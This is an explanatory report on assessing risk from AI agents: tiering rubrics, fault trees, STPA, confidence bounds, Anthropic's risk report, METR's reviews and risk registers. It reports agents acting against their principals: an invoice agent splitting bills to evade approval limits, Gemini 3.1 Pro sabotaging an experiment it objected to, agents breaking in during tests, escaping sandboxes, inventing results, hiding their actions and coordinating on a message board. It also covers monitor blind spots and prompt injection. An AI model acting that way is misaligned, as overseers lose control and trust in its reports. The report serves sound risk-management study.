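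Giving the important dimensions more weight does not solve the problem. For a single 5 among 1s to raise the weighted average to 3, the middle of the scale, that dimension would need half of the total weight. At most two dimensions can have that much, and the other four would then have no weight. The assessor could instead keep equal weights and lower the threshold for the top tier to 1.67. But an agent with four scores of 2 and two of 1 also averages 1.67, so four mild concerns would count as much as one severe one.

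Averaging the scores is a mistake because a low risk score on one dimension can offset a high score on another. The invoice agent has no authority over other agents, but that doesn't help recover a stolen payment. When each dimension can lead to serious harm on its own, the agent's overall score should be its highest score on any dimension.

However, some dimensions are dangerous only in combination. An agent that summarises public news without supervision scores 3 for autonomy, which puts it in Tier 3 even though it can hardly hurt anyone. Multiplying likelihood by impact would give a more sensible rating. The highest-score rule also puts an agent with one 3 in the same tier as an agent with twelve.

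Liu and colleagues consider the objection that their rule is too strict. Their example is ambient voice technology, which Britain's National Health Service introduced despite its high-risk features and which they credit with large gains in efficiency. They reply that flagging a severe property early gives developers time to build protections around it. That is a reasonable defence, but the tiers still have to separate agents from each other. Of the seven sample agents they score, four are in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1. A company with 200 agents in Tier 3 will need another way to decide which to review first, and the average would be useful for that.

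### Two agents and a new tool

Say the company with the invoice agent also has an agent that reads supplier contracts and answers questions from staff. It reads one internal folder, keeps no memory and acts only when somebody asks. Later the company gives it an email tool so it can send routine questions to suppliers without approval. An assessor applying the TrustX rubric might score the agents as follows.

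| Dimension | What earns a 3 | Contract reader | Reader with email | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | No real-time oversight | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Decision scope | Decisions for the whole enterprise | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Continuous autonomous loops | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Action authority | Full authority to execute transactions | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| System reach | Access to third-party systems | 1 | 3 | 3 |
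| Blast radius | Harm to the whole enterprise or the public | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Persistence | Long-term memory | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Reversibility | Irreversible or cascading actions | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Control authority | Command of a fleet of agents | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Regulated or most valuable data | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | Combining or inferring data across sessions | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Data egress paths | Several tools or external routes out | 1 | 3 | 3 |
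| **Average** | | **1.08** | **1.83** | **2.33** |
| **Tier** | | **2** | **3** | **3** |

The contract reader is in Tier 2 only because the contracts are confidential. Adding the email tool raises six of the agent's scores and moves it to Tier 3. That seems right, because a supplier who hid instructions in a contract could already make the agent give a wrong answer, and might now get it to send out a competitor's prices.

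If a person had to approve each email, the autonomy score would return to 1, but the agent would stay in Tier 3 because three other scores would still be 3. If the mail system blocked all messages to outsiders, those scores would probably fall to 2 and the agent would go back to Tier 2. IMDA likewise prefers limits that the surrounding system enforces to limits written into the agent's instructions.

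IMDA's factors separate the original contract-reading agent from the invoice agent in the same way. Staff can check the first agent's answers against the contract, whereas the invoice agent moves money through an outside system and takes its input from strangers' emails. The first rates low on impact and fairly low on likelihood, while the second rates high on both. Under the Dayos method, the company would also rate filing a bill, paying it and changing bank details separately.

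In another of IMDA's cases, Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of the bank OCBC, uses agents to read clients' tax filings and company reports and draft a memo on where the clients' wealth came from. The agents make no decisions, and staff check the memo. TrustX still puts these agents in Tier 3, alongside the invoice agent, if the assessor counts clients' tax records as regulated data.

Strong safeguards do not necessarily lower the tier either. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources sets which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. Hardware blocks anything outside those limits, and the agent never sees names, salaries or bank details. Its data-sensitivity score could therefore be 1, but it stays in Tier 3 because it executes payments. This is defensible because the tier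 decides how closely somebody examines the agent, and the limits protect the company only if they work as intended.

### Scores rest on judgement

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that different users may score the same agent differently, and their own examples show how much this matters. Their rubric gives a 3 for full authority to execute transactions, but their sample transaction agent, of a type that makes purchases and payments, gets a 1 for both action authority and reversibility and ends up in Tier 2. Their sample decision-support system only gives advice, but it is in Tier 3 because it reads regulated data. They expect code-completion tools to be in Tier 1, but their sample tool is in Tier 2 because it remembers the session and sees confidential code.

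Such disagreements matter more when the highest score determines an agent's tier, since changing one 3 to a 2 can move the agent down a tier. A team that wants to launch quickly has an incentive to choose the lower score. The company could reduce this problem by having someone outside the team score the agent independently. It could also start with facts that are easier to check than a score, such as whether the agent can execute code, as GovTech Singapore's Agentic Risk and Capability Framework does.

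The autonomy score is especially easy to get wrong because it depends on how carefully people review the agent's actions. A manager who approves every payment within two seconds provides little oversight, even if the documented process includes human review. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals and how long they take. Very few rejections may mean that the agent's proposals are good or that reviewers aren't reading them, so the company also needs to check a sample of the approvals.

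None of these methods estimates the probability of a severe failure. A high likelihood score means only that the assessor expects more trouble from that agent than from others.

### Permissions change after approval

A tier describes an agent on the day of the assessment. Liu and colleagues call this a static snapshot and tell users to reassess the agent when its capabilities, tools or setting change. That works only if somebody notices the change. Adding the email tool in the example would probably trigger a review, but permissions can also grow through small approvals that nobody thinks of as a change to the agent.

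In another of IMDA's case studies, Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, loses a user's permission to edit files at the end of each session, but can keep permission to run a particular kind of command for the whole project. A user who allows it to download documentation may also be allowing a download with a second, riskier command attached, because both match the same pattern. CodeBuddy can require fresh approval when a command looks suspicious, even if the user has already allowed that type. Without such a check, an agent could accumulate permissions over time that are each sensible but that no assessor has considered together.

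Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) raises a related objection to the Berkeley profile. The profile recognises that an agent's scope can expand and contract as it works, but it relies on permissions defined in advance. It also recommends checkpoints after a certain time without supervision or a certain number of calls to other software, by which point the agent may already have done the damage. The objection to checkpoints is fair, as the invoice agent's first call to the bank could be the bad payment. But PPC Land reports that the profile also includes human review of high-risk actions and checks on an agent's plans before it carries them out. The Stanford article proposes comparing every action with the approved limits as it happens, one of 48 controls in its author's own catalogue. This would catch actions outside the limits, but the company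 would still need to review the limits themselves in case they had become too loose.

IMDA recommends keeping a central record of every agent and its permissions, and defining what triggers a new review. A company can then compare what an agent can do today with what the assessor approved.

### Agents that are safe alone

TrustX gives a group of agents the tier of its riskiest member, which understates the risk when the danger comes from the combination. For example, one agent might read salaries listed by staff number while another reads a directory of names and staff numbers. An assessor might give each a 2 for data sensitivity, but if the agents share a memory, either can work out what everybody earns. The assessor would do better to list everything the agents can do together and score the group as if it were one agent.

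Still, no list of permissions would predict everything agents do. For example, IMDA says pricing agents at competing companies might observe each other's prices and settle on higher ones without being told to collude. Inside one company, a customer-service agent might offer refunds that a revenue-protection agent keeps blocking, even though both are doing their jobs. The Berkeley center proposes testing agents together, according to PPC Land, because an agent that passes alone may still contribute to harm in a group.

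The assessor also has to know which agents are in contact with each other. Nobody would have had a reason to score OpenAI's test agents as a group until they set up their message board.

### The gap in US bank guidance

Banks already have a version of this idea for ordinary models, such as those that predict loan defaults. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other bank regulators, describes judging model risk in aggregate as well as model by model. For aggregate risk, banks should consider how models depend on each other and whether they share data or assumptions. A bank running dozens of agents on the same underlying model would do well to assess them this way too.

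But a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The exclusion fits the document's definition of a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, which is not what an agent does when it pays bills. The guidance is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets, and it is not enforceable.

The footnote doesn't exempt agents from supervision either. It tells banks to use their own risk management to choose suitable safeguards for whatever the guidance leaves out. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads this as keeping agents under the general expectations that apply to any bank, and notes that the regulators plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including agents. Liu and colleagues cite the guidance as a reason to put customer-facing transaction agents in at least Tier 2, but it cannot support that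 placement because, as they point out themselves, it excludes agents.

Supervisors have begun to fill the gap. The OCC, one of the regulators that issued the April guidance, has a framework for examiners that extends model risk management to AI and includes illustrative risk tiers for agents. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners in September. A bank that puts its payment agent in a low tier may therefore have to defend that choice to an examiner who uses different tiers.

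## Can the chance of a severe failure be estimated?

A company can use risk tiers to decide which agents to examine first, but the tiers don't measure how often severe failures will happen. The company needs at least a rough probability to decide whether a safeguard is worth its cost. It can estimate the rate of common failures, such as late payments, by counting them, but severe failures are too rare for that. Analysts therefore either calculate the probability from the chances of smaller events or infer it from tests in which the failure seldom or never happened. Both methods can be wrong by a large factor when applied to agents.

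### A fault tree for an unauthorised payment

Fault tree analysis starts from an unwanted event and works backwards to its causes. Engineers use it to trace faults in complex machinery, and the trees can be large. The 126 trees in *JFTA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models diagnose malfunctions, average 140 nodes. Causes are connected by gates. Under an OR gate, any one cause is enough, so the analyst adds the causes' probabilities if they are small. Under an AND gate, all the causes must occur together, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities, which is valid only if the causes are independent.

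Suppose an analyst wants to estimate how often the invoice agent pays the wrong account. For every million bills, the agent misreads the account number on 800 and follows a fraudster's false bank details on 200 (all figures here are invented). Either error leads to a bad payment attempt, so an OR gate joins them, and the total is 1,000 attempts. Before a payment reaches the bank, a second agent looks for fraud and a program compares the account number with the supplier database. Each of these safeguards misses 2% of bad payments. The wrong account receives money only if the agent attempts a bad payment and both safeguards miss it. This is an AND gate, so the analyst multiplies 1,000 by 0.02 twice and gets 0.4 wrong payments per million bills.

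But the second agent also looks up suppliers in the database. Suppose that in 10 of the 1,000 cases, the fraudster has already tricked somebody into changing the supplier's record. Both safeguards would approve the payment in those 10 cases.

| | Independent safeguards | Shared database |
|---|---|---|
| Bad payments attempted, per million bills | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that each safeguard misses | 2% | 2% |
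| Share that both miss | 0.04% | 1.01% |
| Bad payments made, per million bills | 0.4 | 10 |
| Frequency at 100,000 bills a year | One every 25 years | One a year |

The risk is 25 times higher, even though each safeguard still misses 2% when tested alone. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. To diagram it correctly, the analyst gives the false database record its own branch, which accounts for about 99% of the risk. Improving the two checks in other ways would therefore barely reduce the risk. Phoning the supplier on the number in the original contract would cut it to about one per million bills, even if the call exposed only nine in ten bad payments.

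Agents probably fail from shared causes more often than mechanical parts do. If the agent that makes payments and the agent that checks them run on the same model, for example, a sentence that fools one may well fool the other.

An analyst could look for realistic branches in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), which studies 13,602 documented faults from 40 agentic systems and measures which faults, symptoms and root causes tend to occur together. The probabilities of those branches are harder to find, because an analyst cannot calculate them from a collection of faults without also knowing in how many runs nothing went wrong.

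### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The invoice agent discussed earlier split a large bill to stay below its approval limit. The limit and the bank both worked as designed. A fault tree would include this case only if somebody had thought of it. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, where they argue that an AI system can find new ways to fail that are not in the diagram. They add that engineers can divide a power grid into generators and breakers with known failure rates, but cannot divide a neural network this way.

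Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) focuses on how a system is controlled rather than on which parts might break. The analyst lists the losses to prevent, maps who controls what, and notes what feedback each controller receives. For each control action, the analyst then asks whether harm could follow if it is not taken, is taken when it shouldn't be, comes too early or too late, or lasts too long or not long enough. Finally, the analyst works out why any of these might happen.

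*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) applies STPA to a coding agent inside a typical AI company. The paper models three controllers: the safety and security staff, the software engineer, and the agent itself, which changes the company's code. One unsafe action it identifies is the safety staff stopping the agent too late. This could happen because the staff recognise the danger but have to follow a slow procedure, or because the warning reaches them late or not at all.

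They published this in June 2026, and OpenAI's response in July had both problems. Staff were slow to stop the tests after an alert, and the leaders had not heard about the agents' message board. Late action and missing feedback are fairly safe predictions for any large organisation, but a fault tree of component failures could easily have left them out. The invoice agent has the same weakness if the manager who can revoke its bank credentials sees its payments only in a weekly statement.

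Carlucci and colleagues also used a related method to study how safeguards weaken during normal work. In their model, one layer of company policy sets the agent's instructions, its sandbox, the rules for reviewing its code and the thresholds for alerts. Under pressure to work faster, staff grant exceptions, delete alerts that never reveal a problem and keep the same review rules while the amount of code grows. Each decision may be reasonable, but together they weaken every safeguard at once, much as the false database record did. A model upgrade can have this effect immediately if the monitors are still calibrated to the old model.

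*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a published argument for keeping an AI system under control. It finds that the method can identify causes of harm that a less structured analysis may miss, and suggests using it to check the coverage of other methods.

STPA does not produce a probability. Carlucci and colleagues considered numerical modelling but rejected it, partly because a catastrophic loss of control has never happened and so has no historical frequency. They also declined to rank their hazards, since estimates from public documents would give "a false impression of quantitative grounding". They acknowledged that other analysts would plausibly find different hazards. A company can still use STPA to find branches missing from its fault tree.

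### Orders of magnitude

Probabilistic risk assessment, which often includes fault trees, estimates the likelihood and severity of whole sequences of events. It became prominent in the Apollo space programme, and nuclear engineers use it to estimate how likely different chains of failures are to damage a reactor's core.

Wisakanto and colleagues adapt the method to AI by replacing exact figures with bands, each of which might cover a factor of ten. An assessor traces paths from what the system can do to the harm that could follow, gives each path a likelihood band and a severity band, and records the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card.

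For the invoice agent, an assessor might choose 1 to 10 wrong payments per million bills and a loss of 10,000 to 100,000 euros per wrong payment. At 100,000 bills a year, the expected loss is between 1,000 and 100,000 euros a year. This range is very wide, but it is enough for some decisions. Phone checks that cost 500 euros a year and prevent nine in ten losses are worth buying even at the bottom of the range. A new payment system that costs 200,000 euros a year is not worth buying even at the top, unless a single loss could ruin the company.

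The bands are still judgements. An assessor with no evidence about a path can only record an opinion in numerical form, and a path nobody has thought of gets no band.

### What clean test runs can prove

Suppose a company runs an agent *n* times without a failure. If each run independently fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, because any higher failure rate would make *n* runs without a failure even less likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

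After 10,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 300 in a million, which would mean 30 wrong payments a year for the invoice agent. The test could not show which column of the table above is right, since 10,000 bills would most likely produce no wrong payment at either rate. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean runs, and the company would have to start counting again whenever it changed the model.

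Safety researchers often have far fewer runs. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models 20 times each in a simulation where an agent had to run an AI training experiment that it had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of its 20 runs, for example by replacing the experiment's data with zeros. Ten models never sabotaged it, but with only 20 runs per model the upper bound is about 14%, so any one of those ten might still do so one time in seven.

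Lynch and colleagues warn that 20 runs are enough to show that a behaviour recurs, but not to rank the models. They also searched for a scenario that would make models misbehave, and developed it mainly on two of the models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's rate of 11 in 20 therefore does not show how often it would sabotage ordinary work. Gemini also wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test.

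### Three incidents in 141,000 runs

Anthropic's first search of its cybersecurity tests found three break-ins in 141,006 runs, or about 2 per 100,000. Allowing for chance alone, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.4 to 6 per 100,000, assuming break-ins occur independently at a constant rate. At the low end, three or more break-ins would occur in that many runs only about 2.5% of the time, and at the high end, three or fewer would be equally unlikely.

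The calculation only allows for luck, so it doesn't show that the true rate is probably in that interval. For one thing, the runs were not independent. Runs of the same exercise share its configuration errors, and runs of the same model share its tendencies. If a developer repeats 100 exercises 100 times each, and results within an exercise have a correlation of only 0.1, the standard formula from survey statistics gives each run 1/(1 + 99 × 0.1), or about an eleventh, of the information in an independent run. The developer's 10,000 runs are then equivalent to about 920 independent ones, and if they are all clean, the upper bound is about 3,300 in a million instead of 300.

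The chance of a severe failure is even harder to estimate when agents communicate. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and an analyst could count that as one incident or 700.

The count of three also left out the fourth incident, which Anthropic found later. If a search finds only half of the incidents, the rate appears to be half of what it is. The incidents also differed in seriousness. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic is less worried about the fourth than about the others, largely because the model repeatedly tried to abandon its task.

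The estimated rate depends even more on which runs are included. When Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, it found the same four incidents. That is less than one per 100 million transcripts, about 2,500 times lower than the first figure. Both rates are correct, but they apply to different conditions. The 141,006 runs were cybersecurity tests that Anthropic believed had involved internet access, which made them unusually dangerous. In most of the larger collection, a break-in was never likely.

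In tests at Britain's AI Security Institute, agents took unauthorised actions in 8% of runs, nearly 4,000 times Anthropic's first figure, though the 8% includes less serious offences than break-ins. OpenAI's experiments with the ordinary ChatGPT setup suggest that everyday use may be much safer than any of these tests. A company whose agent pays invoices cannot take the agent's failure rate from any of these figures, because none of the tests involved that task.

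### How Anthropic argues that its risk is low

AI companies have to judge the risk from their own agents despite these problems. One danger covered in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that a model working inside the company deliberately tampers with its systems or safety research. The report covers models that existed by 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2.

Anthropic divides the expected harm into three factors: the probability that a model has a dangerous tendency, the harm if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The calculation resembles a fault tree, but Anthropic mostly uses words instead of numbers. For example, it rates a severe tendency that would show up across many situations as "very unlikely" and harm from such a tendency as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". It rates the overall risk as low.

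The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the division into factors an accounting identity, which is true by definition and helps only if somebody can measure the factors. He is right, though writing them out at least lets a critic say which one is wrong.

Much of the argument depends on the claim that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning that they could not plan serious harm without leaving signs that monitors would notice. If so, the fact that Anthropic has seen no such plans is good evidence that there are none. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false, so those claims share a common cause of failure.

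The same problem affects the claim that safeguards would catch a dangerous model because it would need several attempts. If monitors have a 30% chance of catching each attempt, ten independent attempts would all go undetected only about 3% of the time. But if the monitors have a blind spot, as Anthropic's newer ones did for the Mythos 5 break-in, they may miss all ten. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had overlooked three break-ins in its own tests, and asks whether the company would notice a plot.

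Safeguards can also be missing entirely. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* takes its headline figure from the August report and adds that the filters were off for eleven months. An assumed miss rate of 1% for dangerous requests would have been too low for all of those conversations, since the filters could not block any requests.

To its credit, Anthropic published these facts itself and lowered its confidence. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company is "less confident" in its assessment of Model 2 than in its earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer show improvements in what models can do.

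### What outside reviewers found

METR, which also investigated the Hugging Face attack, has reviewed several of these reports. In February, Anthropic rated the danger that agents take over AI research and speed it up as very low for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees with that rating but considers the published evidence inadequate to support it.

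Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for Anthropic's models, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Even if all 16 had chosen that answer, each could have believed that the chance was 40%.

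Five of the 16 respondents did not choose the lowest answer at first. After Anthropic contacted them, four chose it and one never answered directly. METR points out that employees may feel pressure in such conversations to make the risk sound lower, though it saw no sign of strong pressure here. The survey also introduced the key question as being about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommends neutral wording, more respondents and an option such as "<1% chance".

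METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. But it objected to the reasoning, because an agent that ran all the experiments while people chose the direction would not have fully automated research but could still speed it up enormously.

By November, METR and Anthropic disagreed more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR again agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but thinks it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

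Readers cannot check much of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic could also veto the review of its February report. It had the same right in October over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic redacted nothing from these last two reviews, but reviewers who need the company's permission to publish have a reason to soften their criticism.

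METR has also compared companies in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which The Decoder describes in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models and non-public information for the report. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including by escaping sandboxes, inventing results and hiding what they had done. This is good evidence that more than one developer has the problem. Estimating a rate would also require the number of runs and an idea of how hard each company looked for incidents. METR now wants companies to log such incidents systematically, which would help with both.

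### Are the numbers worth having?

The best argument for numbers is that they make assumptions visible. A reader can't tell from the phrase "two strong safeguards" whether both rely on the same database. But an analyst who gives each safeguard a 2% chance of failure and multiplies the two figures is assuming that they fail independently, and a colleague can challenge that. Anthropic's survey didn't ask for percentages, so readers can't tell whether the employees meant 1% or 40%. Numbers can also be compared, and Wisakanto and colleagues want estimates that let decision-makers do this across many kinds of risk.

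The argument against numerical estimates is that a precise figure can hide how little anyone knows. "Two per 100,000, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 6" sounds like a measurement, and a busy manager will remember the figure and forget the conditions attached to it. No interval accounts for behaviour that nobody has imagined, such as test agents building a message board. A company can also choose the denominator that makes its agents look safest.

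Numerical estimates are most useful for comparing safeguards. Even if the estimate of attempted bad payments is ten times too low, the phone call still removes nine-tenths of the remaining risk. Estimates are also useful for failures that are common enough to count. A probability for a catastrophe that has never happened is an informed opinion at best, and a company should publish it with its reasoning and avoid any decision that would be disastrous if the figure were ten times too low. Some safeguards limit the loss however likely the failure is. If the bank enforces a cap of 20,000 euros a day, the invoice agent cannot lose more than that in a day.

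## What goes into a risk register for agents, and what follows from it?

After estimating a risk, a company has to decide whether to reduce it, accept it or switch the agent off. A risk register records that decision and the reasons for it. A person who has never seen the agent should be able to learn from a good entry what could go wrong, who is responsible for preventing it and when to stop the agent. The published examples cover what could go wrong better than they cover who is responsible or when to stop the agent.

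### Source, failure mode and hazard

GovTech Singapore's Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework includes a draft register that other organisations can adapt. Khoo and colleagues build each risk in it from a source within the system, a failure mode and at least one hazard. In their three failure modes, the agent performs badly, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or resource malfunctions.

The source of a risk can be a component, such as the model or its memory, or part of the design, meaning how the agents connect, what each may access and how staff monitor them. Otherwise it is one of 13 capabilities, such as running code or making business transactions. Khoo and colleagues list capabilities instead of tools because many search tools do the same job, while a single tool for a code repository can allow many different actions.

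They sort hazards into nine categories. Four concern security: data, applications, networks, and identity and access. The other five concern safety: illegal activities, discrimination, inappropriate content, harm to users, and misrepresentation.

Suppose an agent searches the web and opens a page containing hidden instructions. The source of the risk is the agent's internet access, and the failure mode is manipulation by an outsider. The hazard could be any of the nine, because the attacker can ask for any action the agent can take.

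GovTech Singapore's *Controls for agentic systems* gives three safeguards for this risk. Two are at level 0, which means a team cannot waive them. The agent should use a search service that returns structured data instead of copying whole pages, and a filter should check for planted instructions. The third safeguard, favouring results from verified websites, is at level 1, which means a team may adapt it to its circumstances. Level 2 is for good practices that matter mainly in high-risk systems.

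The draft register covers 46 risks and recommends 88 safeguards. Eighteen risks come from components and design, so they are relevant to every agent. The other 28 depend on what the agent can do. Six of those concern generated content, such as insults or invented facts, and only two concern business transactions, namely those outside approved limits and leaked payment credentials. The register will therefore help a team building a chatbot more than one building a payment agent.

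The levels are also inconsistent. Human approval of high-impact actions is at level 1 in one place, but human confirmation of "high-impact or irreversible tool actions" is at level 0 in another. None of the four safeguards for business transactions is at level 0, but a company whose agent pays suppliers should still require approval for large, irreversible payments.

### Cutting the list down

A team can't work on 46 risks at once. GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* shows how its staff shortened the list for a fact-checking system made of six agents. They scored 35 risks from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, multiplied the two scores, and kept the six risks with a product above nine. Instructions planted on websites scored 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood because the system depends on web pages. Deleting files scored 1 for both because the agents could only read them.

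The team then chose safeguards for the six risks and asked what could still go wrong. One remaining problem was that the agents might not recognise unreliable sources in specialist subjects, so the team decided to start with small trials in which experts check the answers.

Setting the cut-off needs as much care as the scoring. GovTech Singapore's *For Governance Teams* suggests three thresholds, depending on how much risk an organisation is willing to take:

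| Type of organisation | Keeps a risk on its list if |
|---|---|
| Conservative, such as a hospital or bank | Impact and likelihood are both at least 3, or impact is at least 4 |
| Moderate, such as an online shop | Impact and likelihood are both at least 3 |
| Aggressive, such as a new start-up | Impact is at least 4 and likelihood at least 3, or impact is 5 |

Under these rules, a catastrophic but very unlikely risk stays on the start-up's list but drops off the online shop's, which is presumably a mistake. Multiplying the scores causes the same problem, since 5 times 1 is well below 9. A company should list any risk that could kill somebody or close the business, whatever its likelihood score, because that score is usually the least reliable part of the entry.

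GovTech also tells organisations to adjust the scales. Its sample classes any loss above $1 million as catastrophic, but a loss of about that size would barely affect a large bank and might put a small importer out of business.

### The AGENTSAFE register

*AGENTSAFE*, by Khan, Joyce and Habiba of IBM (2025), offers a shorter register for an agent that helps doctors make diagnoses. Each of the register's six rows links a capability to a risk, a category and a scenario. The categories come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 risks. In one scenario, a doctor's agent and a pharmacy's agent unintentionally authorise a prescription without the required human oversight. A clinician could read that row and judge whether the scenario might happen.

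But the table has no columns for likelihood, impact or owner, so a hospital could not tell which risk to deal with first. It also mixes causes, such as "plan drift", with harms, such as "covert data exfiltration". GovTech's separate fields for failure mode and hazard prevent this confusion.

AGENTSAFE is stronger on what to do once a risk is in the register. Khan and colleagues turn each category of risk into a rule that software enforces whenever the agent uses a tool. For example, an entry about patient records leads to read-only access. They also turn the risks into 50 to 100 test scenarios and require a person's approval for some actions. If the agent misbehaves, responses range from slowing it down to shutting it off permanently. They suggest that a hospital might require its system to halt unauthorised access to patient records within 200 milliseconds, 99.9% of the time.

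That figure is illustrative, because Khan and colleagues present a plan for validating their framework but no results. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that theirs has not been evaluated empirically either. Both registers are reasonable starting points, but nobody has shown that organisations using them have fewer incidents.

### A complete entry for the invoice agent

The entry below covers the fraud that got past both safeguards in the earlier fault tree, and it uses the same invented figures. The scores follow GovTech's sample scales, with euros in place of dollars.

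| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | A fraudster tricks an employee into changing a supplier's bank details in the database, then emails a bill with the same details. The agent pays it. |
| Source | Capability: business transactions |
| Failure mode | Manipulation by an outsider |
| Hazard | Fraud, and loss of the company's money |
| Likelihood | 4 out of 5. This should happen about once a year, because both existing checks rely on the altered database. |
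| Impact | 3 out of 5. Each wrong payment costs between 10,000 and 100,000 euros. |
| Reversibility | Low. The bank may recall a payment if someone reports it the same day. After that, the money has probably gone. |
| New safeguards | (1) The agent can read bank details but not change them. (2) Before the first payment to a new account, an employee phones the supplier on the number in the original contract. (3) The bank pays at most 5,000 euros in total to a new account during its first 30 days. (4) A log that the agent cannot edit records every payment and phone call. |
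| Residual risk | Likelihood 2, impact 2. The phone call should expose nine frauds in ten, leaving one every ten years. Each should cost at most 5,000 euros if the real supplier asks for its money within 30 days. |
| Owner | Head of accounts payable |
| Residual risk accepted by | Finance director, 1 December 2026 |
| Warning signs | A supplier chases a bill that the company has already paid. Two suppliers have the same account number. The log shows a payment to a new account but no phone call. |
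| Stop rule | Anyone who sees a warning sign suspends the agent's access to the bank and phones the bank, without asking permission. The finance director decides when to restart the agent. |
| Review date | 1 March 2027, or sooner if an event reopens the entry |

The new safeguards reduce the expected loss from at least 10,000 euros a year to about 500. The entry does not include the manager's approval of payments above 5,000 euros as a safeguard, because the manager would probably compare the bill with the altered database. It also excludes emailing the supplier, since the fraudster may control the mailbox. The bank's limit is valuable because it still works when the database is wrong and the phone call fails. However, it will delay some large payments to honest suppliers who have changed banks, so the finance director needs a way to lift it.

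Other ways of losing money need their own entries. When the agent splits a bill to avoid asking for approval, the money goes to the right account, so neither the phone call nor the limit on new accounts would stop the payments.

### What the safeguards do

Minimal permissions mean giving an agent only the access its task requires. The invoice agent needs to read bank details but not edit them. GovTech's draft register goes further and recommends that an agent only propose transactions, while a separate program carries them out. The agent then never holds the bank credentials, so an attacker who takes control of it cannot steal them from it. The separate program still needs its own rules, or it will pay whatever the agent proposes.

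Requiring a person's approval before an agent takes an irreversible action gives that person a chance to stop a mistake. GovTech Singapore gives the example of a company that requires a manager's approval above $1,000 and a director's above $10,000. In another of its examples, a financial firm has two people approve every transaction and adds a text-message confirmation above $50,000.

Having a human approve every action rarely works for long. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, adds in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* that people tend to trust an automated system too much after it has performed reliably. Reviewers are therefore likely to be careless once an agent has been right 2,000 times in a row. It is better to ask for fewer approvals and give reviewers information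 that did not come from the agent, such as the original contract.

A spending limit caps how much money an agent can move, and a rate limit caps how many actions it can take in a given time. The company with the invoice agent normally handles about 50 bills an hour. A limit of 100 payments an hour would hardly ever delay legitimate work, but it would stop a faulty agent from sending thousands of payments in a morning. Spending limits should apply to the total paid to a supplier as well as to each payment, because otherwise an agent can get around them by splitting a bill.

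Logs record what an agent did, while monitoring means checking its activity soon enough to intervene. GovTech's draft register puts logging all the model's inputs and outputs at level 0. For a small organisation without a central logging system, GovTech suggests saving the records to files and having the security team review them weekly. A weekly review would be too late to recall a payment, so the invoice company could instead have someone check a short list of payments to new accounts every afternoon.

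### Who may accept the remaining risk

GovTech Singapore offers no standard template for assessing residual risk. It leaves the development team to decide whether the risk is acceptable, although a central governance team can audit the paperwork. This is convenient, but the developers may not bear the loss if the agent fails. *ARCvisor* (2025), a paper on GovTech's assessment software, describes keeping human decisions in the process so that people remain accountable, but this does not settle which people should be accountable.

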